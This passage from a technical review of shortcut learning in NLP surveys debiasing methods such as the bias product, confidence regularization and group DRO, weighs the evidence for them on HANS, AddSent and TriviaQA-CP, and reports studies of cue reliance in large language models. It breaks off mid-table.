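| Learned-mixin +H | 84.0 | 66.2 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

Reweighting scored highest, ahead of all three ensemble methods. But it led the bias product by only 1.3 points, and individual reweighting runs ranged from 62.5% to 74.5%, so the order of these two methods could easily be due to chance. Clark and colleagues suspected that the ensembles increased BERT's usual variation between runs.

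Both methods improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs but lowered it on entailed ones. The bias product had the larger effect. On pairs that test the lexical overlap heuristic, it raised accuracy from 49% to 81% for non-entailed pairs and lowered it from 96% to 54% for entailed ones. Some of the overall gain may therefore come from a weaker preference for answering "entailment" rather than from better use of grammar. Learned-mixin +H kept almost all of the accuracy on entailed pairs but still got nearly two thirds of the non-entailed pairs wrong.

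The recurrent network improved much less. Its HANS score rose from 50.6%, about chance, to 53.7% with the bias product, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 78.7% to 76.6%.

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) repeated the BERT experiment and found similar results. Accuracy on HANS was 61.1% with ordinary training, 64.9% with learned-mixin and 69.2% with the bias product. They also applied the methods to a different pattern in MNLI, the cues in the hypothesis. Both methods raised accuracy by two to three points on MNLI's "hard" examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. But accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell from 84.3% to 83.5% with the bias product and to 80.5% with learned-mixin.

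### AddSent

For Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, the bias-only model scores each sentence of the paragraph by TF-IDF, which measures the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to rare ones. Every word in a sentence gets the same score, so the model cannot locate the answer within the sentence. Clark and colleagues used an updated version of BiDAF as the main model and combined it with the bias-only model separately for the start and the end of the answer.

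They also tried a filtered version that ignores pronouns and numbers when it counts shared words, because the distractors never contain pronouns or numbers from the question. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | AddSent, filtered | Ordinary SQuAD, filtered | AddSent, unfiltered | Ordinary SQuAD, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.54 | 80.61 | 42.54 | 80.61 |
| Reweighting | 41.55 | 80.59 | 42.74 | 80.51 |
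| Bias product | 47.17 | 78.63 | 44.41 | 78.22 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.25 | 80.39 | 42.00 | 80.46 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 51.84 | 75.94 | 48.30 | 74.14 |

The best result was a gain of 9.3 points on AddSent, with a loss of 4.7 points on ordinary SQuAD. The same method raised F1 on AddOneSent from 53.91 to 60.66.

Learned-mixin without the penalty did not help, because the main model had learned to ignore the bias-only model. With the filtered scores, the average weight *g* was 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it. Clark and colleagues attribute the high value to the weakness of the bias-only model, which spreads its probabilities over all the words in a sentence. These probabilities can be multiplied many times before they become extreme.

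The 9.3-point gain relied on knowing which penalty worked best on AddSent and that certain words were absent from its distractors. Without the filter, which used the second fact, the gain was 5.8 points. The bias product with unfiltered scores used neither fact. It gained 1.9 points on AddSent and lost 2.4 on ordinary SQuAD, which is probably the fairest estimate of what the method could do for someone who knew that models match words but had never seen AddSent. With the filter, the bias product gained 4.6 points.

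Training on varied distractors, as Wang and Bansal did, works far better on this test than ensemble training and reduces accuracy less on ordinary questions. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that additional training examples can easily solve AddSent and HANS. They wanted to find out how much a model could improve from general knowledge of its likely shortcuts.

### TriviaQA-CP

Clark and colleagues built the last dataset themselves from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They sorted the questions into those about people (roughly 25%), those about places (20%) and the rest. The Location version has no questions about places in the training data and only questions about places in the test data. The Person version is split the same way for questions about people.

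To sort the questions, they first labelled some automatically by matching typical phrases such as "What is the family name of" and by looking up the answers in a database of people and places. They trained a classifier on these labels, then corrected it with 1,100 questions that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. The final classifier was about 95% accurate, so a few questions of the excluded kind probably remained in the training data. Each question came with one paragraph that contained the answer.

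In the Location version, the answers to the training questions are never places, so a model trained on it may learn to avoid place names. The bias-only model captures this tendency with a program that marks names in the text as people, places or organisations. It gives every word that is not part of a name the same average score, so its scores favour some kinds of name over others without favouring names in general.

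The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly. The "ordinary" columns are for test questions of the same kinds as the training questions.

| Method | Location, places | Location, ordinary | Person, people | Person, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.2 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 55.3 |
| Reweighting | 40.1 | 59.2 | 40.0 | 55.4 |
| Bias product | 44.4 | 60.0 | 40.6 | 55.2 |
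| Learned-mixin | 41.2 | 61.6 | 41.3 | 56.1 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 47.8 | 57.7 | 44.4 | 54.8 |

The method reduced accuracy on ordinary questions less here than on SQuAD. Learned-mixin +H gained 6.5 points on questions about places and lost 1.5 on ordinary ones, and the bias product improved both scores on the Location version. The gains on questions about people were smaller. Clark and colleagues suggest that the main model did not reliably distinguish people from organisations and other groups, and so had not learned to avoid people's names as strongly.

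The pattern in TriviaQA-CP exists only because the researchers removed one kind of question. The dataset is a good test of whether the method can suppress a known preference, but results on it are weak evidence about how the method handles patterns that come from workers' writing habits.

### How weak the bias-only model has to be

In most of the evaluations, the better score on changed data came with a lower score on ordinary data. Some loss is unavoidable, because the patterns do predict the labels in ordinary data. Clark and colleagues also attribute part of the loss to the main model learning little from examples that the bias-only model already solves, which in effect leaves it with less training data. An ideal method would still make the main model learn to solve these examples, but without relying on the patterns, whereas the ensemble only reduces the reward for solving them.

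This matters more when the bias-only model is good at the task. One of He and colleagues' bias-only models adds up the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order. It reached 81.2% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 61.8% for their hypothesis-only model. They acknowledge that part of this accuracy must reflect useful information about meaning, not just artefacts. The main model then gets a weaker training signal for learning that information.

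In their 2020 experiments, Clark and colleagues found that the method could fail completely when they replaced the specially designed bias-only models with general-purpose models that were smaller than the main model but saw the whole input. On ordinary VQA, the small model could reach 67% by itself, compared with 73.4% for the full one. A main model trained with one of these small models always did poorly, and sometimes scored little better than chance, probably because it had learned to avoid valid ways of solving the task along with the shortcuts.

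The bias-only model therefore has to be good at using the shortcut and bad at everything else. In their 2019 experiments, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer ensured this by choosing the model's inputs by hand. They could do this only because earlier researchers had already identified the shortcut or because they had created it themselves.

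## Later debiasing methods and the objections to them

Clark and colleagues' 2019 method usually lowered accuracy on ordinary test data, and it worked only for shortcuts that someone had already identified. Most later methods try to fix one of these problems. Researchers have usually tested them by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI and measuring its accuracy on HANS.

### Residual fitting

He and colleagues arrived at the bias product by starting instead from the idea of a residual, which in statistics is the part of a quantity that a first model fails to predict. They train the main model so that the sum of its scores and the bias-only model's scores predicts the label. Because the softmax turns a sum of scores into a product of probabilities, this training is the same as with the bias product.

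Their version shows more clearly how the loss differs from the ordinary one. Let *p*(*k*) be the main model's probability for label *k*, *b*(*k*) the bias-only model's, and *c* the correct label. Apart from a constant, the loss on one example is

−ln *p*(*c*) + ln(the sum of *p*(*k*)*b*(*k*) over all labels *k*)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second rises when the main model gives high probability to the same labels as the bias-only model. Suppose again that the bias-only model gives the first label a probability of 0.8, and that this label is correct in eight cases out of ten. If the main model copies these probabilities instead of giving each label one third, the first term falls by 0.46 on average but the second rises by 0.68, so copying the cue increases the total loss.

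He and colleagues compared residual fitting with a cruder method, deleting every training example that the bias-only model gets right. With a bias-only model based mainly on word overlap, BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 84.5% after ordinary training, 81.7% after residual fitting and 51.7% after deletion. Deletion does so badly because the bias-only model is wrong about every remaining example, so the main model learns to contradict its predictions.

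Residual fitting did more harm to weaker models. The accuracy of an older model that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8% on MNLI. BERT improved on all three types of non-entailed pair in HANS, but He and colleagues trained the debiased BERT for eight epochs and the ordinary one for four. Tu and colleagues later found that longer fine-tuning alone raises accuracy on HANS, so the extra epochs may explain part of the improvement.

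### Keeping accuracy on ordinary data

Utama and colleagues confirmed that the bias product loses accuracy on MNLI mostly on examples that the bias-only model can solve. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the failure on HANS.

Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps every example at full weight and changes the target instead.

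1. They train an ordinary BERT, the "teacher", and record its probabilities *t*(*k*) for each training example.
2. They train a bias-only model and record β, its probability for the correct label.
3. They raise the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them to add up to one: *s*(*k*) = *t*(*k*)^(1−β) / (the sum of *t*(*j*)^(1−β) over all labels *j*).
4. They train a new BERT to match these softened probabilities. Its loss is −Σ *s*(*k*) ln *p*(*k*).

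The table shows the targets when the teacher's probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

| β | Target probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.68, 0.16, 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Unless β is 1, the new model still learns which label the teacher ranks highest, but training doesn't push it to be very confident on examples that a shortcut alone could solve.

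Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%, while accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, about the same as with the bias product. Part of the HANS gain came from distillation itself rather than from correcting for the shortcut, since a model that Utama and colleagues trained on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities reached 64.4%.

The method worked less well for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Word overlap alone predicts almost 80% of the labels in that training set, and the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of the examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. Many of the targets were therefore nearly uniform and gave the model little to learn from. The table gives accuracy on a challenge set of question pairs with high word overlap.

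| Method | Same meaning (%) | Different meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Bias product | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed a simpler change, debiased focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight:

loss = −(1 − *b*(*c*))^γ ln *p*(*c*)

If γ is 0, this is ordinary training, and if γ is 1, it is the reweighting that Clark and colleagues tested. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2. With that value, each of the eight regular cases in the ten-case example has a weight of 0.04 and each exception a weight of 0.81. The first label's share of the total weight falls from 80% to 16%, well below one third, so the cue becomes evidence against the label it used to predict.

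With BERT, the method raised accuracy on HANS from 61.9% to 69.3% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by only half a point. With InferSent, an older model, it raised accuracy on the "hard" SNLI examples by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy on the full SNLI test set by 10.7 points.

### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

All these methods need a bias-only model designed for a particular shortcut. Several groups have tried to replace it with a model that finds shortcuts by itself, assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task.

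#### Shallow models and weak learners

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, first used an artificial cue to test whether a model learns shortcuts early in training. They added a digit to 30% of the hypotheses in MNLI, and in most of these the digit indicated the correct label. Early in fine-tuning, BERT got nearly every test pair right when the digit was correct and nearly every pair wrong when it was not. A BERT that has seen little data can therefore act as a bias-only model.

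They trained such a "shallow" model on 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs and used its predictions on the rest of the training set. They chose these settings without looking at any challenge set. They required the model to reach about 60–70% accuracy on unseen training examples and to assign a probability above 0.9 to more than 90% of its predictions. A model like this is badly overconfident, so it could teach the main model to predict against a cue, the risk that Xiong and colleagues described.

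Using the shallow model with the bias product raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%. Gradually weakening the shallow model's influence during training recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lowered accuracy on HANS by 1.7 points.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the weak model instead of its training data. This "weak learner" was a version of BERT with 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model. It reached 67% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS it classified 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the others, so it relied almost completely on word overlap.

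Sanh and colleagues also read 1,000 training examples on which the weak learner was confident but wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment when the two sentences shared at least five words. These are the two best-known shortcuts in MNLI, and the weak learner had learned them without anyone specifying them.

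The size of the weak learner matters a great deal. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The larger weak learner had apparently learned too much of the actual task, like the general-purpose models that Clark and colleagues tried.

They also tested the method on Jia and Liang's distractors. The last row adds some of the ordinary loss to the bias product's loss.

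| Training of BERT | SQuAD (F1) | AddSent (F1) | AddOneSent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Bias product with weak learner | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| The same, plus ordinary loss | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

The best gain was about three points, far less than earlier researchers gained by training on varied distractors. The weak learner scored only 41 on SQuAD, and it may have isolated the word-matching shortcut less cleanly than the MNLI weak learner isolated word overlap.

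#### Training both models together

In 2020, Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the smaller model from learning too much. Their mixed-capacity ensembles train a small and a large model together, with the loss

loss = loss of the combined prediction + 0.2 × loss of the small model alone

The second term makes the loss lower when the small model, rather than the large one, stores simple patterns. To stop the large model from learning the same patterns, the method also requires each model's final layer to predict the label as well as it can from that model's own features. If both models learn the same cue, their combined prediction is overconfident. This raises the loss, so training tends to remove the cue from one of them.

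This requirement was essential on VQA-CP. Without it, the ensemble scored 59.1%, about 1.5 points above ordinary training. The full method scored 68.4%, about two points below the result with a hand-designed bias-only model. On HANS, the requirement made hardly any difference, and the full method gained 3.4 points.

In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attached the bias-only classifier to the main model's lower layers and trained both at once, so they didn't need a separate model.

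#### Divergence-based regularization

*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) hides the words that a trained model depends on most and penalises a new model if its prediction changes as a result.

1. An ordinary BERT is fine-tuned first, and an attribution method finds the three words in each example that contribute most to its score for the correct label.
2. A small bias-only model predicts the label from those three words. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to hide them.
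3. The main model receives the example with and without the hidden words. Its loss is the ordinary loss plus 1.5 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between its two predictions.

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5%, and accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6%. Li and colleagues state that their method beats all the others on HANS, but their results table lists one other method at 68.7% and another at 68.6%. They also trained for 12 epochs, which could explain some of the gain.

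The hidden words are probably not shortcuts. The small model predicted 97% of the MNLI labels correctly from three words, whereas a classifier that reads the whole hypothesis gets about 55%. This is probably because the attribution method used the correct label to choose the words, so the choice itself revealed the label. The words most associated with contradiction were "not", "no" and "never", and as Joshi and colleagues argued, removing "not" should often change a model's prediction.

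### Scores on MNLI and HANS

The table compares the accuracy of BERT-base models before and after debiasing. Each source trained its own baseline or took one from earlier work. The HANS scores for Sanh and colleagues are averages of their results on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

| Method | Source | Shortcut known in advance | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
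| Bias product | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | Yes | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Yes | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| Shallow model, bias product | Utama and colleagues | No | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| Shallow model, confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | No | 84.5 → 83.9 | 61.5 → 67.7 |
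| Weak learner, bias product | Sanh and colleagues | No | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| Weak learner, plus ordinary loss | Sanh and colleagues | No | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Mixed-capacity ensemble | Clark and colleagues, 2020 | No | 84.3 → 83.3 | 61.0 → 64.4 |
| Divergence-based regularization | Li and colleagues | No | 84.5 → 84.5 | 62.4 → 68.6 |

Nine of the ten methods score between 67.7% and 69.3% on HANS. Scores on HANS vary so much between training runs that the order of these nine means little. The differences on MNLI are more reliable, and the later methods made progress there. Confidence regularization keeps the MNLI accuracy that the bias product loses.

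A better pre-trained model helps more than any method in the table. Without any debiasing, RoBERTa-base reached 74.1% on HANS in Tu and colleagues' experiments. The ensemble variant in *UNMASK* raised RoBERTa's score by another four points, so debiasing can still help a better model.

### Training for the worst group

Other methods divide the training data into groups and try to improve the model's performance on the group where it does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) splits MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailments with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. It contributes less than 1% of the ordinary average loss, so a model can do badly on this group and still have a low average loss.

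Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimises the highest of the six groups' average losses instead of the overall average. At first it barely helped. BERT had enough parameters to fit about 99% of the training examples even in its worst group, which left almost no loss to reduce, but its worst-group test accuracy was only 66.4%. The method worked when they stopped training early, before the model could memorise the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy was then 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

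Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this requirement by training an ordinary model briefly, then training a second model on data in which the examples the first model got wrong appear many times. On MNLI, this raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, about half of what group DRO gained, and lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%.

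On MNLI, the first model's errors did little to identify the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation. This group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the errors. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos where the background is a shortcut, the worst group made up 1.2% of the data but 19.1% of the errors, and the method worked much better.

Just Train Twice still relies on some group labels, because Liu and colleagues used a smaller labelled set to choose its settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% that ordinary training reached with settings chosen for the worst group. Someone therefore still has to know the shortcut, although a few labels may be enough, since 119 labelled examples worked as well as the full labelled set on Waterbirds.

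Retraining only the final layer takes less computation. This approach assumes that the network has already learned useful features but that its final layer gives them too little weight. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the network on one part of the data and retrains the final layer on another. This method generally matched or beat group DRO and Just Train Twice on image and text tasks.

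Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simply balancing the labels gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO on toxic comments, and *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites similar evidence from other work. Some of the gains from group-based methods may therefore come from correcting uneven labels rather than from reducing reliance on the shortcut.

### Objections to the evidence

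#### Tests with a known design

A model can score higher on VQA-CP just by avoiding answers that were common in training, and Teney and colleagues argued in 2020 that most methods evaluated on the dataset exploited this. They found that even random answers beat the best published results on some question types. They also objected that researchers used the test set to choose settings and measured ordinary accuracy after retraining the model on more balanced data.

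Clark and colleagues partly addressed this in their 2020 experiments. They kept the questions used for choosing settings out of the final score and set aside 40,000 training questions to measure the same model's ordinary accuracy. They also used a weight of 0.2 for every dataset, but they had chosen that weight with the help of data from the changed distributions. Utama and colleagues did better in this respect, choosing their shallow model's settings from the training data alone.

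Reversing the shortcut's answers helps less on HANS, because half of its pairs follow the shortcut. A model that did so would gain on the non-entailed half and lose on the entailed half, as Sanh and colleagues' collapsed model did, scoring 97% and 3%. A milder shift can still raise overall accuracy. With their usual weak learner, accuracy rose by 30 points on non-entailed pairs and fell by 17 on entailed ones. If ordinary BERT already gives entailed pairs somewhat higher probabilities of entailment, requiring a higher probability before answering "entailment" could produce such a gain without any improvement in how the model handles grammar.

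Choosing settings by their results on HANS also raises the HANS score. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did this openly, to allow a fair comparison with Clark and colleagues' tuned results, and their score rose from 69.3% to 72.0%.

#### Cues that remain in the model

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect superficial cues in the internal representations of debiased and ordinary models. The cues were easier to extract from the debiased models, the opposite of what one would expect if debiasing removed them.

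This finding refutes the idea that these methods stop a model from detecting the shortcut, but it does not prove that debiased models use the cues more. A probe shows that information is present, while a challenge set tests whether it determines the answer. A model has to represent negation to understand a sentence, and the bias product may reward it for detecting a cue, because the model can then correct the bias-only model's mistakes.

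It also suggests that the improvement could be fragile, and an experiment on question pairs by Utama and colleagues supports this. They gradually reduced the shallow model's influence until training was ordinary by the end, and the main model's score on the challenge set fell back to the level of a model that had never been debiased.

#### One shortcut at a time

Reducing one shortcut does not automatically reduce others. When Karimi Mahabadi et al. debiased BERT against cues in the hypothesis, its accuracy on HANS fell slightly, from 61.9% to about 60.5%. He et al. found that an improvement may not even carry over to another test of the same shortcut. Their model debiased against word overlap did much better on HANS but worse on entailed pairs whose overlap had been reduced by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis. They note that such odd additions may confuse a model for other reasons.

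Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, make a stronger objection. They found that debiasing can make a model rely more on other, hidden shortcuts, and that even debiasing against all the superficial features in a dataset may not teach a model the task.

One response is to target several shortcuts at once. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiplied the main model's probabilities by those of two bias-only models, one for hypothesis cues and one for word overlap. This gained 6.2 points on HANS and 1.1 on the hard examples in MNLI, close to the gains from using each bias-only model separately on the test for its shortcut.

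Another response is to use methods for shortcuts that researchers have not identified. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested it on four other NLI datasets.

| Test dataset | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Change, debiased against word overlap (points) | Change, debiased with shallow model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
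| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 |

Debiasing with the shallow model improved performance on all four datasets, while debiasing against word overlap alone had mixed results. This fits the view that targeting many shortcuts at once works better, but most of the changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Neither response helps if the training data contain too few counterexamples. He and colleagues showed this by adding a word to each SNLI hypothesis that named a label. When the word named the correct label in 90% of the training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points on test data where the word named a random label, while debiased models lost at most about five. When the word was always correct in training, every model did no better than guessing. He and colleagues concluded that such a case requires new or altered examples.

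## Shortcuts in large language models

The debiasing methods above assume that a model learns its shortcuts from one labelled dataset. A large language model usually works from an instruction in the prompt, without training on the dataset it is tested on, so it has less opportunity to learn how MNLI's workers wrote their hypotheses. Distractors can still mislead such models, but this does not show whether they also use the older cues.

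### MNLI without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every noun from NLI sentence pairs and measured how much accuracy eight large language models kept. "Two dogs are running through a field", for example, becomes "Two are running through a". In earlier experiments, people had found many such pairs difficult or impossible to label. A model that still labels them correctly may be using cues in the remaining words, or it may have memorized the complete pair during pre-training.

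To compare models with different ordinary scores, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each one kept:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 87.8% on the complete pairs and 72.8% when the nouns were removed, so its *R* is 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72%.

Damaged text also made some models repeat one answer. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of the MNLI pairs without nouns. For models whose label scores were available, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all pairs before choosing the highest-scoring label. The correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

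They ran the same test on ANLI, which has fewer of the usual cues because its writers had to come up with hypotheses that misled a strong model.

| Model | MNLI, ordinary accuracy (%) | MNLI, *R* without nouns (%) | ANLI, ordinary accuracy (%) | ANLI, *R* without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
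| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept a larger share of its performance on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). The fine-tuned RoBERTa had the highest MNLI figure, but the two OLMo models came close without any fine-tuning on MNLI, and their difference in size made little difference to the result.

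Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning protects against shortcuts, because it comes from one model and 400 pairs per task, and Grok's label scores were not available for the correction. Without the correction, *R* can be far too low on MNLI, as DeepSeek's result shows. Mistral Large 3, the only other large language model without a correction, had the smallest gap among the models that answered directly.

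#### Memory or cues

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested for this by asking a model to fill in missing words, measuring how probable the models found the rarest words in each pair, and searching public OLMo pre-training data for 13-word sequences from the datasets. None of the tests suggested that the models had memorized MNLI in particular. The search found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but 21% of those from MNLI.

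Pairs with a premise in the pre-training data were no more robust than the others. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. However, the search could detect only exact copies, and it found too few of the hypotheses to show whether a model had seen a complete pair.

The researchers then used a hypothesis-only classifier to divide the MNLI pairs into "easy" ones, which it labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it did not. If the models rely on cues in the hypothesis, removing nouns should reduce their accuracy less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. Keeping only nouns and verbs should reduce it more on the easy pairs, because that removes "not", "no" and "never". Both predictions held for Qwen and the two OLMo models, though the differences were only 2 to 8 points. When nouns were removed,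 GPT-4o instead lost 9 points more on the easy pairs than on the hard ones.

New pairs gave clearer results. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the test wrote the hypotheses. They imitated MNLI for half of them and were told to avoid its best-known cues for the other half. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those where the volunteers' label matched the intended one. This left 168 MNLI-style pairs, 148 "cue-free" pairs and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

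When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs (62–74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42–59%). Memorization cannot explain this, because none of the models could have seen the pairs. Grok also kept more on the MNLI-style pairs when nouns were removed, so reasoning did not stop it from benefiting from the cues.

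The experiment probably exaggerates how much these cues matter on MNLI itself. The hypothesis-only classifier labelled 65.5% of the new MNLI-style pairs correctly, compared with 54.3% of the real ones. Proebsting and Poliak had found a similar exaggeration in hypotheses written by older language models.

The cues also explain only part of the contrast with ANLI, since the models kept 37–57% on the cue-free pairs. ANLI's labels seem to depend more on specific details than MNLI's do. When the researchers removed numbers instead of nouns, the four open-weight models kept 96–98% on MNLI but 65–71% on ANLI.

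With all the words in place, the models scored 93–98% on the cue-free pairs, so they can draw the inference without the familiar cues, at least on pairs that a volunteer found clear. A good score on MNLI does not show whether a model drew the inference or relied on the cues.

Knowledge can also make a model robust to missing evidence. On BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance when given no evidence. A classifier that read only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably answered from their knowledge of biology.

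### Sentence patterns in training data

In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model brings to any prompt, from "acquired" ones, which it learns from examples in the prompt. An instinctive shortcut can come from words that often occur together. Given the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", a model may report that Gates founded Microsoft, although the sentence only describes a visit.

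Grammar can provide a less obvious cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns (fixed sequences of word types, such as adverb, verb, name, verb). In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 statements of fact, giving each topic its own sentence pattern. They worded the statements vaguely because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal the topic. A country, for instance, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a place. They then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern and in another topic's pattern, such as a fact about a country in the pattern for artistic genres. The table shows how often the largest model, with 13 billion parameters,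 gave the expected name.

| Wording | Pattern for the same subject (%) | Pattern for another subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same types | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

The 93% for antonyms is a failure because the model gave the same name even though the sentence expressed a different relation. But the pattern alone was not enough, since the model gave the expected name only 13% of the time with random words. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore not typical of these results. The paraphrases are better evidence for a link between pattern and subject, because a new sentence structure lowered the model's score by 10 points, while a familiar structure from the wrong subject lowered it by 54.

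The training data linked each pattern to one subject by design. Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models using FlanV2, a collection of training instructions built from fixed templates. On a sentiment task with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% "in-domain" to 36% "cross-domain", and OLMo-2-7B's fell from 85% to 48%.

These gaps are hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues did not know exactly which examples a model had seen with which templates, so they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model had answered correctly with that template, and as cross-domain otherwise. A model that fails with one wording will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, so some gap would appear even if the model had not linked grammar to subject. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm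 that either model had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

### False reports of drug use

Shortcuts from training data can cause errors in medical records. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to decide from notes on hospital patients' social history whether each patient currently used drugs, had used them in the past, or had no recorded use. They measured the false positive rate, the share of patients without recorded drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users.

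The rate for Llama 3.1 70B was 66.2% when the note recorded alcohol use and 28.8% when it did not. Smoking had a similar effect, with rates of 61.1% and 29.8%. Drinking, smoking and drug use may well be correlated among real patients, but the task was to report what the note said about drugs.

Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the rate in the first group from 66.2% to 55.2%. The mentions therefore caused some of the errors, but removing them closed less than a third of the gap between the two groups. Notes that record drinking probably differ from the rest in other ways too, such as mentioning smoking more often.

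Sakib and colleagues also tried several changes to the prompt.

| Prompt for Llama 3.1 70B | False positives, alcohol use recorded (%) | False positives, no alcohol use recorded (%) | Gap (points) |
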